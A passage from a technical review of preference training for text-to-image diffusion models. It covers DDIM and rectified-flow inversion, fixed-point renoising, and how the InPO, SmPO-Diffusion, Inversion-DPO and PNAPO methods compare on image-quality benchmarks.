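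The earlier example of vivid, muted and middling images shows how smoothing can make things worse. The pooled scores were 0 for vivid and muted images and 0.16 for middling ones. Comparisons between vivid and muted images therefore get a soft label of 0.5 and drop out of training. Comparisons between a middling image and either of the others get a soft label of 0.54 and a small weight of 0.08, so the only comparisons left in training are those that favour the middling image.

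With the original labels, 46% of those remaining comparisons would go against the middling image, and these would hold its margin at about 0.16 if the network treated similar pairs alike. When a reward model picks the winners, the middling image wins every time. The average push at the start of training is 0.04 in both cases, but with geometric averaging there are no opposing labels to stop the margin from growing. Conservative DPO with the same soft label would stop it at 0.16.

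Zhang and colleagues estimate uncertainty from the training process, which has a similar limitation. An unstable prediction could come from two nearly equal images or from two opposing groups of users. Their method also takes predictions from several saved versions of the model and multiplies how far they contradict the label by how much they differ from one another. If all the predictions contradict a mistaken label to the same degree, that label could therefore keep nearly its full weight.

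The best reply to the objection is that a developer training one model for everyone may have no better option. If half the users want vivid images and half want muted ones, moving the model towards either style helps one group and hurts the other. Leaving the reference model's balance alone is defensible and better than ordinary DPO, which follows a single annotator's choice when a pair has only one label. Smoothing also prevents the network from memorising thousands of nearly arbitrary choices. This reply works for evenly divided pairs but is weaker for the middling images, where small average advantages can add up to a large shift.

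Real vote shares would fix part of the problem. A reward model can predict a clear winner for a pair on which people disagree, especially if the people who labelled its training data had similar tastes, but votes on the pair itself would show the disagreement. Vote shares would also make conservative DPO more useful, since the accuracy of its target margin depends on the accuracy of p̂. Collecting ten judgments for every pair in Pick-a-Pic v2 would take about 8.5 million choices, but researchers could collect votes for a few thousand pairs and check whether 70% of people choose the winner when p̂ is 0.7. Some datasets, such as the one used to train HPSv3, already have enough votes to try this.

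A vote of five to five still gives p̂ = 0.5 whether the ten voters were indifferent or divided. To tell these cases apart, researchers could let people say that two images are equally good, as Pick-a-Pic did, and keep those answers in the training data. They could also ask how strong each preference is, or have the same people judge the pair again later. If the voters are divided, no single value of p̂ can represent them, and the training data has to include who chose which image.

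## Inversion and renoising: finding the noise behind an image

Inversion methods run the deterministic DDIM sampler backwards to try to find the noise that produced an image. Most of them come from research on image editing, where the aim is to regenerate an image from its noise with a changed prompt, but preference training can use them too.

Inversion looks for noise from which a particular model would generate a given image. A photograph has no original noise, and an image from another generator has none for that model. Most Pick-a-Pic images came from generators other than Stable Diffusion 1.5, so even a perfect inversion method applied to Stable Diffusion 1.5 would not recover their original noise. At best, it would find noise from which Stable Diffusion 1.5 could have generated them.

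### Running the sampler backwards

Written out in full, the earlier formula for a DDIM step is

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε) / √α_t + √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε, where ε = ε_θ(x_t, t, c)

Multiplying both sides by √(α_t/α_{t−1}) and collecting the noise terms gives the noisier image from the cleaner one:

x_t = √(α_t/α_{t−1}) · x_{t−1} + (√(1 − α_t) − √(α_t/α_{t−1} − α_t)) · ε

In the earlier one-pixel example, a DDIM step took the pixel from 1.0 to 0.91, with α_t = 0.64, α_{t−1} = 0.81 and a predicted noise of 0.9. The inversion formula gives 0.889 × 0.91 + 0.213 × 0.9, which is 1.0 again.

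*Inversion-DPO* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula with these coefficients. Lu and colleagues' SmPO-Diffusion paper omits a factor of √α_t from the noise term. The error comes from rearranging the DDIM step, which Song and colleagues write with every image divided by its own √α. Multiplying that equation by √α_t should change both terms, but the SmPO-Diffusion version changes only the first. That version would return the pixel to 1.05, and at α_t = 0.04 it would make the noise term five times too large. This is probably only a misprint, since errors of that size would produce noisy images unlike any the network saw in training.

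The correct formula is exact but circular. The ε on the right is the network's prediction at x_t, the image that the formula is supposed to find. The circularity is easiest to see when a single step covers the whole distance from the finished image. Then α_{t−1} = 1 and the formula becomes

x_t = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t, c)

This equation is the forward noising formula with the network's prediction in place of randomly drawn noise. In their InPO paper, Lu and colleagues describe the random noise in Diffusion-DPO as a rough approximation of the equation's solution.

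The usual workaround is to evaluate the network at the previous image, replacing ε_θ(x_t, t, c) with ε_θ(x_{t−1}, t, c). "DDIM inversion" normally means the formula with this shortcut. If the network in the one-pixel example predicts 0.8 at a pixel value of 0.91, the shortcut gives 0.98 instead of 1.0. The next step starts from this slightly wrong value, so errors accumulate on the way to pure noise.

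### Where the shortcut fails

The shortcut works when the prediction barely changes between neighbouring noisy images. This is often true with many small steps, and Song and colleagues found that reconstructions from recovered noise became more accurate as they added steps. The assumption is a bad one for newer models that generate an image in one to four large steps. In *ReNoise*, Garibi, Patashnik and colleagues (2024) inverted photographs with SDXL Turbo, a four-step version of SDXL, and regenerated them. The results had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of only 11.8 decibels. PSNR measures how closely two images match, and a gain of 10 decibels means a tenth of the squared error.

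Adding steps helps less near the finished image. Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026), in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, found that the shortcut remained inaccurate there even with 1,000 steps. Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024), in *There and Back Again*, measured each step's error separately by starting the step from the true noisy image saved during generation. In plain areas such as sky, most of the error arose in the first 10% of inversion steps.

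Garibi and colleagues also found poor reconstructions for very detailed images and for some prompts. An empty prompt could make inversion with SDXL unstable.

Strong guidance also amplifies an error in either of the two predictions, about sevenfold at a common guidance scale of 7.5 (w = 6.5 in the earlier formula). Editing programs therefore often invert without guidance and regenerate with it, as *Enhancing Text-to-Image Editing via Hybrid Mask-Informed Fusion* (2024) describes. But guidance also changes the path, so regeneration drifts away from the noisy images found during inversion.

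Null-text inversion corrects this drift. *Noise Map Guidance* (2024) explains that it adjusts the numbers representing the empty prompt at every step until the guided sampler reaches the noisy image recorded during inversion. In Garibi and colleagues' comparison, null-text inversion took three minutes per image, while plain inversion took nine seconds. It makes the reconstruction more accurate but doesn't change the recovered noise.

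### Renoising as fixed-point iteration

The shortcut's estimate of x_t is usually closer to the true value than x_{t−1} is, so evaluating the network at this estimate should give a better prediction and hence a better estimate. Repeating this step is called fixed-point iteration, because the goal is a value that the formula leaves unchanged.

The equation x = 0.9 + 0.2x, whose solution is 1.125, shows how this works. Putting 1 into the right-hand side gives 1.1, putting in 1.1 gives 1.12, and putting in 1.12 gives 1.124. The error becomes five times smaller each round, falling from 0.125 to 0.025, 0.005 and 0.001.

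ReNoise does the same with images. At each noise level, it proceeds as follows:

1. Run the network on x_{t−1} and use the inversion formula to get a first estimate of x_t.
2. Run the network on that estimate, at the same noise level t.
3. Return to x_{t−1} and apply the formula again with the new prediction. This is one renoising iteration.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a chosen number of times, then take a weighted average of some or all of the estimates.

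Every iteration starts again from x_{t−1} and changes only the predicted direction, so repeating the step doesn't keep adding noise. Each iteration runs the network once, as an ordinary inversion step does.

Averaging helps when the estimates overshoot the solution. For x = 0.9 − 0.8x, the solution is 0.5, and starting from 1 gives 0.1 and then 0.82. Their average, 0.46, is much closer to the solution than either estimate. But in the first equation, where the estimates approach the solution from one side, averaging 1.1 and 1.12 gives a worse answer than keeping 1.12. Garibi and colleagues chose the weights by experiment. For SDXL, they used one renoising iteration, averaging the two estimates at the least noisy quarter of the levels and keeping only the second at the other levels. SDXL Turbo needed nine iterations.

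### When the estimates converge

The error shrinks in x = 0.9 + 0.2x because the right-hand side changes by only 0.2 when x changes by 1. With 2x in place of 0.2x, the error would double every round. For an image, the corresponding number is the coefficient of ε in the inversion formula multiplied by the largest factor by which the network can magnify a small change in its input. If this product stays below some number less than 1 throughout a region that contains all the estimates, they converge to the only solution in that region. In the one-pixel example the coefficient is 0.213, so the network's prediction must change by less than about 4.7 for each unit change in the pixel. Smaller steps reduce the coefficient, which makes convergence easier.

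Garibi and colleagues estimated the product for SDXL on 32 images and found values below 1 at every noise level and iteration they tested. The values were highest at low noise levels, except at the first step, where they were near zero. The distance between successive estimates also fell roughly exponentially. This is good evidence that renoising usually converges on SDXL, but 32 images can't show that it always does, and other models may behave differently.

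Convergence also solves only one step at a time. If x_{t−1} is wrong, the iteration finds an accurate solution to the wrong equation.

Garibi and colleagues tested whether renoising was worth the computation by giving every method 100 runs of the network, counting both inversion and regeneration. They tested SDXL on 3,865 photographs.

| Inversion steps | Renoising iterations per step | Generation steps | PSNR |
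|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 26.0 |
| 80 | 0 | 20 | 25.0 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 20.2 |
| 25 | 2 | 25 | 29.6 |
| 20 | 3 | 20 | 29.9 |
| 10 | 8 | 10 | 28.2 |

Fewer steps with more careful estimates gave better reconstructions than many steps with the shortcut. On SDXL Turbo, nine iterations raised PSNR from 11.8 to 19.7, and averaging raised it to 21.5.

Staniszewski and colleagues got the opposite result with about 50 network runs for inversion, on 2,000 images that SDXL itself had generated. Plain DDIM inversion reached a PSNR of 27.6, while three versions of ReNoise reached between 22.4 and 25.6. The best of these ran the network only once per step, as plain inversion does, so its lower score probably comes from the extra correction that ReNoise applies to make the noise look more random, not from the iterations. The versions with more iterations scored even lower, but they also used fewer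 steps.

### Exact reconstruction or Gaussian noise

Neighbouring values in recovered noise are often correlated, unlike those in the independent Gaussian noise a sampler starts from. In Staniszewski and colleagues' tests on SDXL, the strongest correlations between values in small patches averaged 0.155 in recovered noise and 0.036 in true noise. The recovered noise also varied too little in plain parts of the image, so traces of the image remained visible in it. These traces restrict editing, because an edit that changes the prompt still starts from noise containing the outline of the old image.

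ReNoise includes two penalties to reduce the problem. One discourages correlations between pairs of pixels. The other compares small patches of the predicted noise with the network's prediction for a randomly noised copy of the same image. The penalties made images easier to edit but lowered PSNR on SDXL Turbo from 21.5 to 18.4. Garibi and colleagues recovered the loss by also adjusting the fresh noise that some samplers add at each step, which brought PSNR to 22.1. This fix doesn't apply to the DDIM sampler, which adds no such noise.

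Staniszewski and colleagues found a simpler remedy. They replaced the first few inversion steps, where most of the error arises, with forward noising, then used DDIM inversion for the remaining steps. The table shows the effect on DiT, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet photographs.

| Share of steps replaced | Correlation in the recovered noise | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.05 |
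| 2% | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 4% | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.15 |

True noise also had a correlation of 0.04. On SDXL, replacing 2% of the steps lowered PSNR only from 27.6 to 27.1. Removing most of the correlation required replacing 4% of the steps, which lowered PSNR to 25.7. The recovered noise now depends partly on a random draw, so inverting the same image twice gives different results. This can help with editing because it produces several versions of an edit.

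A method can reconstruct an image accurately without finding the noise that produced it. Zeng and colleagues tested this with small models that generate faces, bedrooms and churches. They generated the images themselves, so they knew the true starting noise. They also generated images from points between the true noise and the recovered noise, which should all have resembled the original if the two were close. Fixed-point methods reconstructed the original well, and more accurately than plain DDIM inversion, but did badly on the points in between, where DDIM inversion did better.

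Zeng and colleagues' method treats the first inversion step separately. It uses gradient descent to adjust a guess for x_1 until a DDIM step from it produces the finished image, then uses fixed-point iteration for the remaining steps. This gave the best results on all their measures. Gradient descent failed at every later step, and they do not know why. The models they tested had no prompts or guidance, so the method may not work as well on Stable Diffusion.

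Reconstruction can also look bad when the recovered noise is nearly right. *Instability in Diffusion ODEs* (2025) shows that generation can magnify small errors in the noise. Under the paper's assumptions about how real and generated images are distributed, the probability of this instability approaches one as the number of image dimensions grows. PSNR is a natural measure for editing, where the regenerated picture matters, but it is therefore unreliable for preference training, which uses the noisy images themselves.

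### Inverting rectified-flow models

For a rectified-flow model with step size h, the inversion equation is

x_t = x_{t−h} + h · v_θ(x_t, t, c)

where v_θ is the predicted direction. It has the same circularity as DDIM inversion. If trajectories were perfectly straight, the direction would be the same at both ends of the step and the shortcut would be exact. In practice they curve. Dao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SteerFlow*, derive a limit on the resulting reconstruction error, ignoring smaller terms:

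error ≤ (M · h / L) · (e^L − 1)

M is the fastest rate at which the direction changes along the trajectory, and L is the most the network can magnify a change in the image. Halving the step size halves the limit, but doubling L from 3 to 6 raises it about tenfold.

Fixed-point iteration converges when h is less than 1/L, the same kind of condition as before. Yet Dao and colleagues found that extra iterations at every step made reconstruction fluctuate instead of steadily improving. Each step is meant to match the direction at the next noise level, but refining the next step then changes that direction. They instead iterate several times at the first step only, then run the network once at each later step, starting from the previous step's direction. With 30 steps and five iterations, this takes 4 extra network runs instead of 120. Reconstruction then improved consistently as they added iterations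 to the first step.

Iteration can also end in different places. In *Root-Selecting Fixed-Point Inversion for Rectified Flows via Trajectory Straightness*, Kim, Yoon and Hong (2026) inverted the same image repeatedly from random starting guesses. The estimates nearly satisfied the equation, but the distance between them was about ten times the remaining error. Kim and colleagues interpret them as separate approximate solutions, though very slow convergence to a single solution could leave a similar gap if each iteration shrank distances by no more than about 20%. In either case, a method that stops after a few iterations can return quite different noise depending on where it starts.

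Their method, SelFix, favours the solution that keeps the trajectory straightest. It first computes an anchor, the point that the next step would reach by continuing in the previous step's direction. Each iteration then blends the anchor with the usual fixed-point estimate:

new estimate = λ · anchor + (1 − λ) · fixed-point estimate

The weight λ shrinks towards zero, so the anchor influences which solution the method approaches without permanently shifting that solution. SelFix also averages each fixed-point estimate with earlier ones to reduce overshooting. Kim and colleagues prove that the method converges to the solution nearest the anchor if the fixed-point step never moves two points further apart. The proof applies as the number of iterations goes to infinity, but their experiments used at most ten iterations per step.

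The table compares reconstructions by FLUX.1-dev, a version of FLUX, of the images in the editing benchmark PIE-Bench. Each method used 165 to 168 network runs.

| Method | Approach | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fixed-point iteration | Repeats the inversion step without averaging | 15.1 |
| Simple reversal | Uses the shortcut with many steps | 19.5 |
| RF-Solver | Approximates the curved path more accurately | 21.3 |
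| ReNoise | Averages fixed-point estimates | 23.0 |
| AIDI | Averages fixed-point estimates | 23.0 |
| FireFlow | Approximates the curved path more accurately, with one network run per step | 27.0 |
| SelFix | Averages estimates and favours straight paths | 28.3 |

Plain iteration did worse on FLUX than no iteration, so its good convergence on SDXL does not carry over. Averaging seems to account for much of the improvement. SelFix reached a PSNR of only 16.8 without averaging, but 23.7 with averaging and a random anchor. A straighter path is also not enough on its own. When Kim and colleagues held λ at 0.5, the path became straighter but PSNR fell to 15.5, because the estimates no longer satisfied the inversion equation.

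Wang, Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Free Lunch for Stabilizing Rectified Flow Inversion*, also use the fact that trajectories should be nearly straight. They move each predicted direction a limited distance towards the running average of the directions. This method needs no extra network runs and can be combined with RF-Solver and FireFlow.

Some editing methods do not need accurate noise. *DirectEdit* (2026) aligns regeneration with the stored inversion path at every step, so errors in the path do not spoil the reconstruction. FlowEdit skips inversion and pairs the source image with new random noise at each step, although Dao and colleagues note that its results can vary considerably between random seeds. Neither method better estimates the noisy images that the model would have passed through to produce the finished one.

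## Preference training on recovered noisy images

Diffusion-DPO trains the model on copies of the winner and the loser with random noise added. The model would probably never produce these noisy copies while generating the two images. Inversion-based methods instead train on estimates of noisy images from which the model would generate the winner or the loser.

Lu and colleagues developed three methods of this kind, InPO, SmPO-Diffusion and PNAPO, though PNAPO stores the original noise instead of recovering it by inversion. Li and colleagues developed a fourth, Inversion-DPO.

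### A new target for the network

No random draw ε goes into an inverted image, so the network needs another target. InPO and SmPO-Diffusion use the noise that would connect x_t to the finished image in the forward noising formula:

τ = (x_t − √α_t · x_0) / √(1 − α_t)

The loss keeps its four denoising errors, with τ in place of ε. For example, the tuned model's error on the winner becomes ‖τ^w − ε_θ(x_t^w, t, c)‖².

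Suppose a finished pixel has the value 0.5 and inversion gives 0.94 at α_t = 0.64. Then τ is (0.94 − 0.8 × 0.5) / 0.6 = 0.9. If the network predicts 0.85, its estimate of the finished pixel is (0.94 − 0.6 × 0.85) / 0.8, or about 0.54, which is slightly too bright. Training moves the prediction towards 0.9 and the estimate towards 0.5 if the image is the winner, and moves both the other way if it is the loser.

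DDIM inversion builds x_t by adding a little predicted noise at each step, and τ turns out to be a weighted average of those predictions. With s_i = √((1 − α_i)/α_i) as the ratio of noise to signal after step i, and ε_i as the prediction used in that step,

τ = Σ (s_i − s_{i−1}) · ε_i / s_t

In the example, two steps of equal size in s with predictions of 0.94 and 0.86 would give the target of 0.9, their average. Training on a winner moves the prediction at x_t closer to the average direction of the path between x_t and the finished image. This tends to straighten the path, while training on a loser tends to bend it.

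The model therefore could not start training if the inversion were perfect and took a single step. The sum would have one term, τ would equal the network's own prediction at x_t, and all four errors would start at zero, where the gradient of a squared error is also zero. The model learns only because the path has several steps and is curved, or because the inversion is slightly wrong.

With forward noising, the errors never reach zero because no network can infer exactly which random noise was added to an image. The unpredictable part of the noise changes with every draw and makes the updates more variable. Inversion removes much of this variation, which is the best reason to expect faster training.

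### InPO: one step from each noise level

Diffusion-DPO assigns an image's reward to a whole trajectory. InPO treats the network at each noise level as a generator that makes the finished image in one step, and assigns the reward to the finished image x_0 and a single noisy image x_t. The DPO derivation is then the same, except that the joint probability of x_0 and x_t replaces the probability of the trajectory.

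That joint probability includes the probability of passing through x_t, which is hard to compute. Lu and colleagues remove this term by assuming that the tuned and reference models are equally likely to pass through x_t. This is exactly true at pure noise, where both models start from the same distribution. At lower noise levels it is an approximation that gets worse as the models diverge.

Each training update takes pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2, inverts both images in each pair with ten DDIM steps, computes τ and applies the loss. The run has 400 updates of 1,024 pairs, so it uses fewer than half of the dataset's 851,293 pairs, each once. Before this training, Lu and colleagues fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the winning images and use the result as the reference model. They skip this stage for SDXL because it makes SDXL worse.

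On the HPSv2 test prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached a median PickScore of 21.89 with InPO and 21.27 with Diffusion-DPO. Some of the lead comes from InPO's extra first stage, fine-tuning on only the preferred images, which reached 21.65 by itself. Without that stage, InPO reached 21.76, still well above Diffusion-DPO.

The difference was smaller on SDXL, where the scores were 23.25 and 23.13. InPO's image had a higher PickScore than Diffusion-DPO's for 59% of prompts, but a higher CLIP score for only 47%.

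Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 57.6 hours on H800 processors, compared with 204.8 for Diffusion-DPO. Lu and colleagues report the same 57.6 hours for the run without prior fine-tuning, so the figure evidently excludes the time for that stage.

### SmPO-Diffusion: a few steps and one correction

SmPO-Diffusion uses up to nine inversion steps and then renoises once. It computes τ from the corrected image. The loss also weights each pair by its soft label.

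In the InPO paper, Lu and colleagues rejected fixed-point iteration from a random starting guess as slower and less effective than DDIM inversion. SmPO-Diffusion instead starts the iteration from the DDIM estimate, which should already be close enough for a single correction to help.

Both papers vary the number of inversion steps on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The hours are measured on H800 processors for InPO and on A800 processors for SmPO-Diffusion.

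| Method | Inversion steps | PickScore | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| InPO | 3 | 21.83 | 36.0 |
| InPO | 5 | 21.85 | 43.2 |
| InPO | 10 | 21.89 | 57.6 |
| InPO | 30 | 21.96 | 136.0 |
| SmPO-Diffusion | 2 | 22.06 | 27.8 |
| SmPO-Diffusion | 4 | 22.06 | 32.3 |
| SmPO-Diffusion | 9 | 22.08 | 41.3 |
| SmPO-Diffusion | 19 | 22.11 | 67.3 |

More steps improved both methods slightly. With SmPO-Diffusion, going from 2 steps to 19 raised PickScore by 0.05 and ImageReward from 0.874 to 0.896, but more than doubled the computation. For InPO, each extra step added roughly three to four hours, so ten steps account for about half of the total computation.

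Two steps and a correction give only a crude estimate of the model's curved trajectory, yet they score nearly as well as 19 steps. This suggests that accuracy matters less than Lu and colleagues imply when they attribute the success of SmPO-Diffusion partly to a more accurate estimate of that trajectory. Using noise that the model itself predicts may matter more than predicting it precisely.

The two papers differ on whether to use the prompt during inversion. A guidance scale of 0 ignores the prompt, 1 uses it without amplification, larger values amplify its effect, and negative values push away from it.

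| Guidance scale during inversion | PickScore with InPO | PickScore with SmPO-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| −7.5 | not tested | 21.82 |
| −5 | not tested | 21.89 |
| −1 | not tested | 21.79 |
| 0 | 21.89 | 21.78 |
| 1 | 21.84 | 22.08 |
| 5 | 21.71 | 21.83 |
| 7.5 | 21.74 | 21.81 |

InPO did best without the prompt, and SmPO-Diffusion did best with a scale of 1. It is hard to see why pushing strongly away from the prompt, at −5, should work better than ignoring it, so differences of about 0.1 may be due to chance. In SmPO-Diffusion, a scale of 1 leads by more, but the lead nearly disappears on HPSv2.1 (29.31 at a scale of 1 and 29.22 at 0).

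Inversion at a guidance scale of 0 or 1 does not recover the path that the model follows in use. It estimates noisy images for a sampler without guidance, which would produce a different image from the same starting noise. Lu and colleagues generate their test images with a guidance scale of 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5 for SDXL. Inverting with the stronger guidance would match the sampler better, but it also magnifies inversion errors, and it lowered the scores.

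Training with SmPO-Diffusion took 41.3 hours for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 150.8 for SDXL, including 5.3 hours for training the reward model. Lu and colleagues give 204.8 and 976 hours for Diffusion-DPO. The InPO paper gives the same 204.8-hour figure, although it used faster processors, H800s. So at least one of the two papers is probably comparing hours on different hardware.

### Inversion-DPO: the whole trajectory

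InPO and SmPO-Diffusion train on one noise level at a time. Inversion-DPO inverts each image all the way to pure noise and adds up the differences between the models along the path. Li and colleagues argue that this method reduces the four error terms in Diffusion-DPO to two.

Their derivation starts with the probability of each step. The tuned model gives a Gaussian for x_{t−1} with mean μ_θ, and the reference model gives one with mean μ_ref and the same variance σ_t². The log of the ratio between the two probabilities is

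(‖x_{t−1} − μ_ref‖² − ‖x_{t−1} − μ_θ‖²) / (2σ_t²)

If the tuned model's own inversion produced the trajectory, x_{t−1} is approximately μ_θ. The second squared distance then disappears, and Li and colleagues treat the tuned model's term as constant. The first becomes the squared distance between the two models' means. After converting means into noise predictions and dropping the coefficients, they arrive at the margin

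h = β · Σ_t (d_t^w − d_t^l), where d_t = ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_ref(x_t, t, c)‖²

The loss is −log σ(h), as before. The sum runs over all noise levels, with d_t^w measured on the winner's trajectory and d_t^l on the loser's.

Treating the tuned model's term as constant is valid only if the tuned model did the inversion, but in Li and colleagues' diagram, the reference model does it. Then x_{t−1} is close to μ_ref, the reference model's term is constant instead, and the log-ratio changes sign. For a single value with μ_θ = 0.52, μ_ref = 0.50 and σ_t = 0.1, the log-ratio is +0.02 if the tuned model did the inversion and −0.02 if the reference model did.

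With trajectories from the reference model, the sign in the published formula would push the tuned model away from the path to the winner and keep it close to the path to the loser, making the winner less likely relative to the loser. The opposite sign would be correct. It also fits the diagram's caption, which describes training as matching the winner's noise and moving away from the loser's.

The published loss has another problem, regardless of the sign. Training normally starts with the tuned and reference models identical, so every d_t is zero. The gradient of a squared difference is also zero there, so the published loss would not update the model. Since Li and colleagues report steady improvement, their code presumably computes something slightly different, perhaps using the noise predictions saved during inversion as targets.

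They trained SDXL for 2,000 updates on Pick-a-Pic v2. The table gives PickScore multiplied by 100, to match the scale used for the other methods.

| Model | Inversion steps | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL before tuning | none | 22.3 | 6.07 |
| Diffusion-DPO | none | 22.7 | 6.05 |
| Inversion-DPO | 20 | 22.8 | 6.08 |
| Inversion-DPO | 40 | 22.9 | 6.13 |
| Inversion-DPO | 80 | 23.2 | 6.24 |

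Inversion-DPO seems more sensitive to the number of steps than InPO or SmPO-Diffusion, perhaps because it uses every point on the path. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Inversion-DPO and Diffusion-DPO both scored 21.2.

Ten people also chose which of two SDXL images better matched the prompt. They chose Inversion-DPO's image 67% of the time over the untuned model's and 73% of the time over Diffusion-DPO's. Surprisingly, Diffusion-DPO did worse here than the untuned model, despite having a higher CLIP score.

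Li and colleagues say that training is more than twice as fast as Diffusion-DPO with 20 inversion steps and more than four times as fast with 80, measured in training updates, not computing time. The 20-step version needed 1,000 updates to match what their own Diffusion-DPO run achieved in 2,000. But inverting an image takes 20 or 80 network runs, while Diffusion-DPO needs two for each image in an update. Their Diffusion-DPO run also scored below the officially released model, a gap they attribute to limited hardware.

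A separate experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the noisy images. Li and colleagues trained on a single random noise level per update, as Diffusion-DPO does, but took the noisy image from inversion. SDXL scored 22.8, compared with 22.7 for Diffusion-DPO, and the aesthetic score rose from 6.05 to 6.11. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, neither score changed. The Diffusion-DPO scores are higher than those from Li and colleagues' own run of the method and probably come from the released model, so the models compared may not have had equal training.

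### PNAPO: keeping the original noise

Inversion is necessary only because preference datasets omit the noise that produced each image. PNAPO, which Lu and colleagues designed for rectified-flow models, stores the initial noise x_T for each image along with the prompt and both images. They took 20,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts written by users, after removing unsafe and near-duplicate ones, and generated the images with the model they were about to tune.

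A rectified-flow model follows a nearly straight path, so PNAPO estimates the noisy images by drawing a straight line between the stored noise and the finished image:

x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · x_T

The network is trained to predict the direction x_T − x_0. The loss is the same as in Diffusion-DPO for rectified flow, except that x_T is the noise that produced the image instead of a new random draw. Training needs no inversion, so an update takes no more compute than in Diffusion-DPO. Both ends of the path are exact, and the only error in between comes from the path's curvature.

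Lu and colleagues also offer a proof that PNAPO estimates the trajectory more accurately than forward noising does, but the proof has a gap. It compares two average errors for the middle of the path, one over noise that could have produced the image and the other over unrelated random noise. The inequality does not follow without a further assumption about how these averages compare. The conclusion is still plausible, because a straight line from unrelated noise is unlikely to be close to the path the model took.

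The table shows results on the HPSv2 test prompts and on GenEval, a benchmark that tests whether objects appear in the requested number, colours and positions.

| Model | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | GenEval | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 22.68 | 30.75 | 1.306 | 0.68 | none |
| With Diffusion-DPO | 22.74 | 31.13 | 1.353 | 0.69 | 249.6 |
| With PNAPO | 22.85 | 31.62 | 1.387 | 0.73 | 20.8 |
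| FLUX | 22.95 | 30.50 | 1.175 | 0.65 | none |
| With Diffusion-DPO | 22.97 | 30.84 | 1.185 | 0.66 | 422.4 |
| With PNAPO | 23.19 | 31.71 | 1.217 | 0.69 | 35.2 |

HPSv2.1 also supplied the training labels, so the improvements on the other measures are better evidence. On GenEval, Stable Diffusion 3 improved most at counting, from 0.56 to 0.71, and did not improve at positioning objects.

PNAPO used exactly one-twelfth of Diffusion-DPO's training hours on both models. Since an update takes about as long in either method, PNAPO must have saved most of that time by training for fewer updates. Total training hours do not measure how quickly each method reaches a given score. On FLUX, Diffusion-DPO's PickScore ended only 0.02 above that of the untuned model, and it might have reached that level long before the 422 hours of training ended.

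Making the data also takes about two million network runs, since each of the 40,000 images needs 50 sampling steps. Developers can reuse the data for later experiments with the same model, but a different model needs a new set.

Another experiment on FLUX separates the stored noise from PNAPO's varying β.

| Noise | β | PickScore | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fixed | 22.97 | 30.84 |
| Random | Varying | 23.00 | 30.96 |
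| Stored | Fixed | 23.06 | 31.08 |
| Stored | Varying | 23.19 | 31.71 |

Stored noise alone raised HPSv2.1 by 0.24 and varying β alone raised it by 0.12, but together they raised it by 0.87. Stored noise seems most useful when training also gives more weight to clear preferences, possibly because random noise hides the difference between a clear pair and a close one. A single set of runs is not enough to establish this explanation.

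### Images from another model

The theory behind InPO assumes that the reference model generated both images in each pair, but the images in Pick-a-Pic came from other models.

Inversion can assign noisy images to any picture, including one that the model would almost never generate. For such a picture, the recovered noise may be unlike anything the sampler would draw, and training the network on these noisy images may do little for ordinary generation. Forward noising uses typical noise, but the sampler would not turn that noise into the image.

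InPO includes a fine-tuning stage partly to address this problem. Fine-tuning brings Stable Diffusion 1.5 closer to the Pick-a-Pic images before inversion begins, but it doesn't work for SDXL. Lu and colleagues expect larger mismatches for models such as Midjourney and DALL·E 3, whose training data differ more from those of the Stable Diffusion family.

PNAPO avoids the mismatch by training on the model's own images, which has a different drawback. The model can learn to favour the better of two images it can already make, but its training data contains nothing better than its own output. Pick-a-Pic is useful for a weak model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 in large part because it includes images from stronger generators.

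Li and colleagues also used generated pairs in a second Inversion-DPO experiment, on scenes with several objects. They used an SDXL model adapted to such scenes to make four images for each of 2,785 scene descriptions, then chose the winners using automatic scores. After training, a measure of how well the relations between objects matched the description rose from 0.703 to 0.739. The experiment had no Diffusion-DPO run on the same pairs, so it doesn't show whether inversion works better than Diffusion-DPO on a model's own images.

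### When the inverting model is also in training

The formulas for InPO and SmPO-Diffusion use the tuned model to invert images. This fits the theory, which requires noisy images from the tuned model's own trajectories. But each update to the tuned model changes the recovered images and their targets, so the training program has to invert an image again every time it uses that image. For InPO this adds no repeated work, because no pair comes up twice in 400 updates.

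A change in the network's parameters therefore affects the loss both by changing the prediction at x_t and by changing x_t and τ themselves. Including the second effect in the gradient would require differentiating through every inversion step, which takes much more memory. The practical alternative is to treat x_t and τ as fixed during each update, but the gradient then omits the second effect.

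If the tuned model does the inversion, its estimates for losing images may also get worse as training succeeds. Training tends to bend the paths that lead to these images, and a few large steps follow a curved path less accurately. Measuring how well the model reconstructs winning and losing images at several points during training would show whether this happens.

Because the reference model is frozen, developers can invert each image with it once and save the result. However, the saved noisy images gradually stop matching the tuned model's paths. PNAPO has the same limitation because its stored noise records how the original model made the image. For losing images, this mismatch is partly intended, since training should make the same starting noise lead to a different image. Short training and a large β limit the mismatch by keeping the tuned model close to the reference model.

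### Is random noise the main cause of slow training?

In the SmPO-Diffusion paper, Lu and colleagues attribute Diffusion-DPO's inefficiency mainly to inaccurate estimates from random noise. Li and colleagues also attribute inefficient training to forward noising, as does the PNAPO paper.

The strongest support comes from the InPO run that started from Stable Diffusion 1.5 without prior fine-tuning. It trained on human labels from the same dataset as Diffusion-DPO, and its PickScore was 0.49 higher than Diffusion-DPO's after much less training. The smaller batches and shorter run could explain some of that difference. Inversion also changes the typical size of the denoising errors, so the same β does not restrain the two methods equally.

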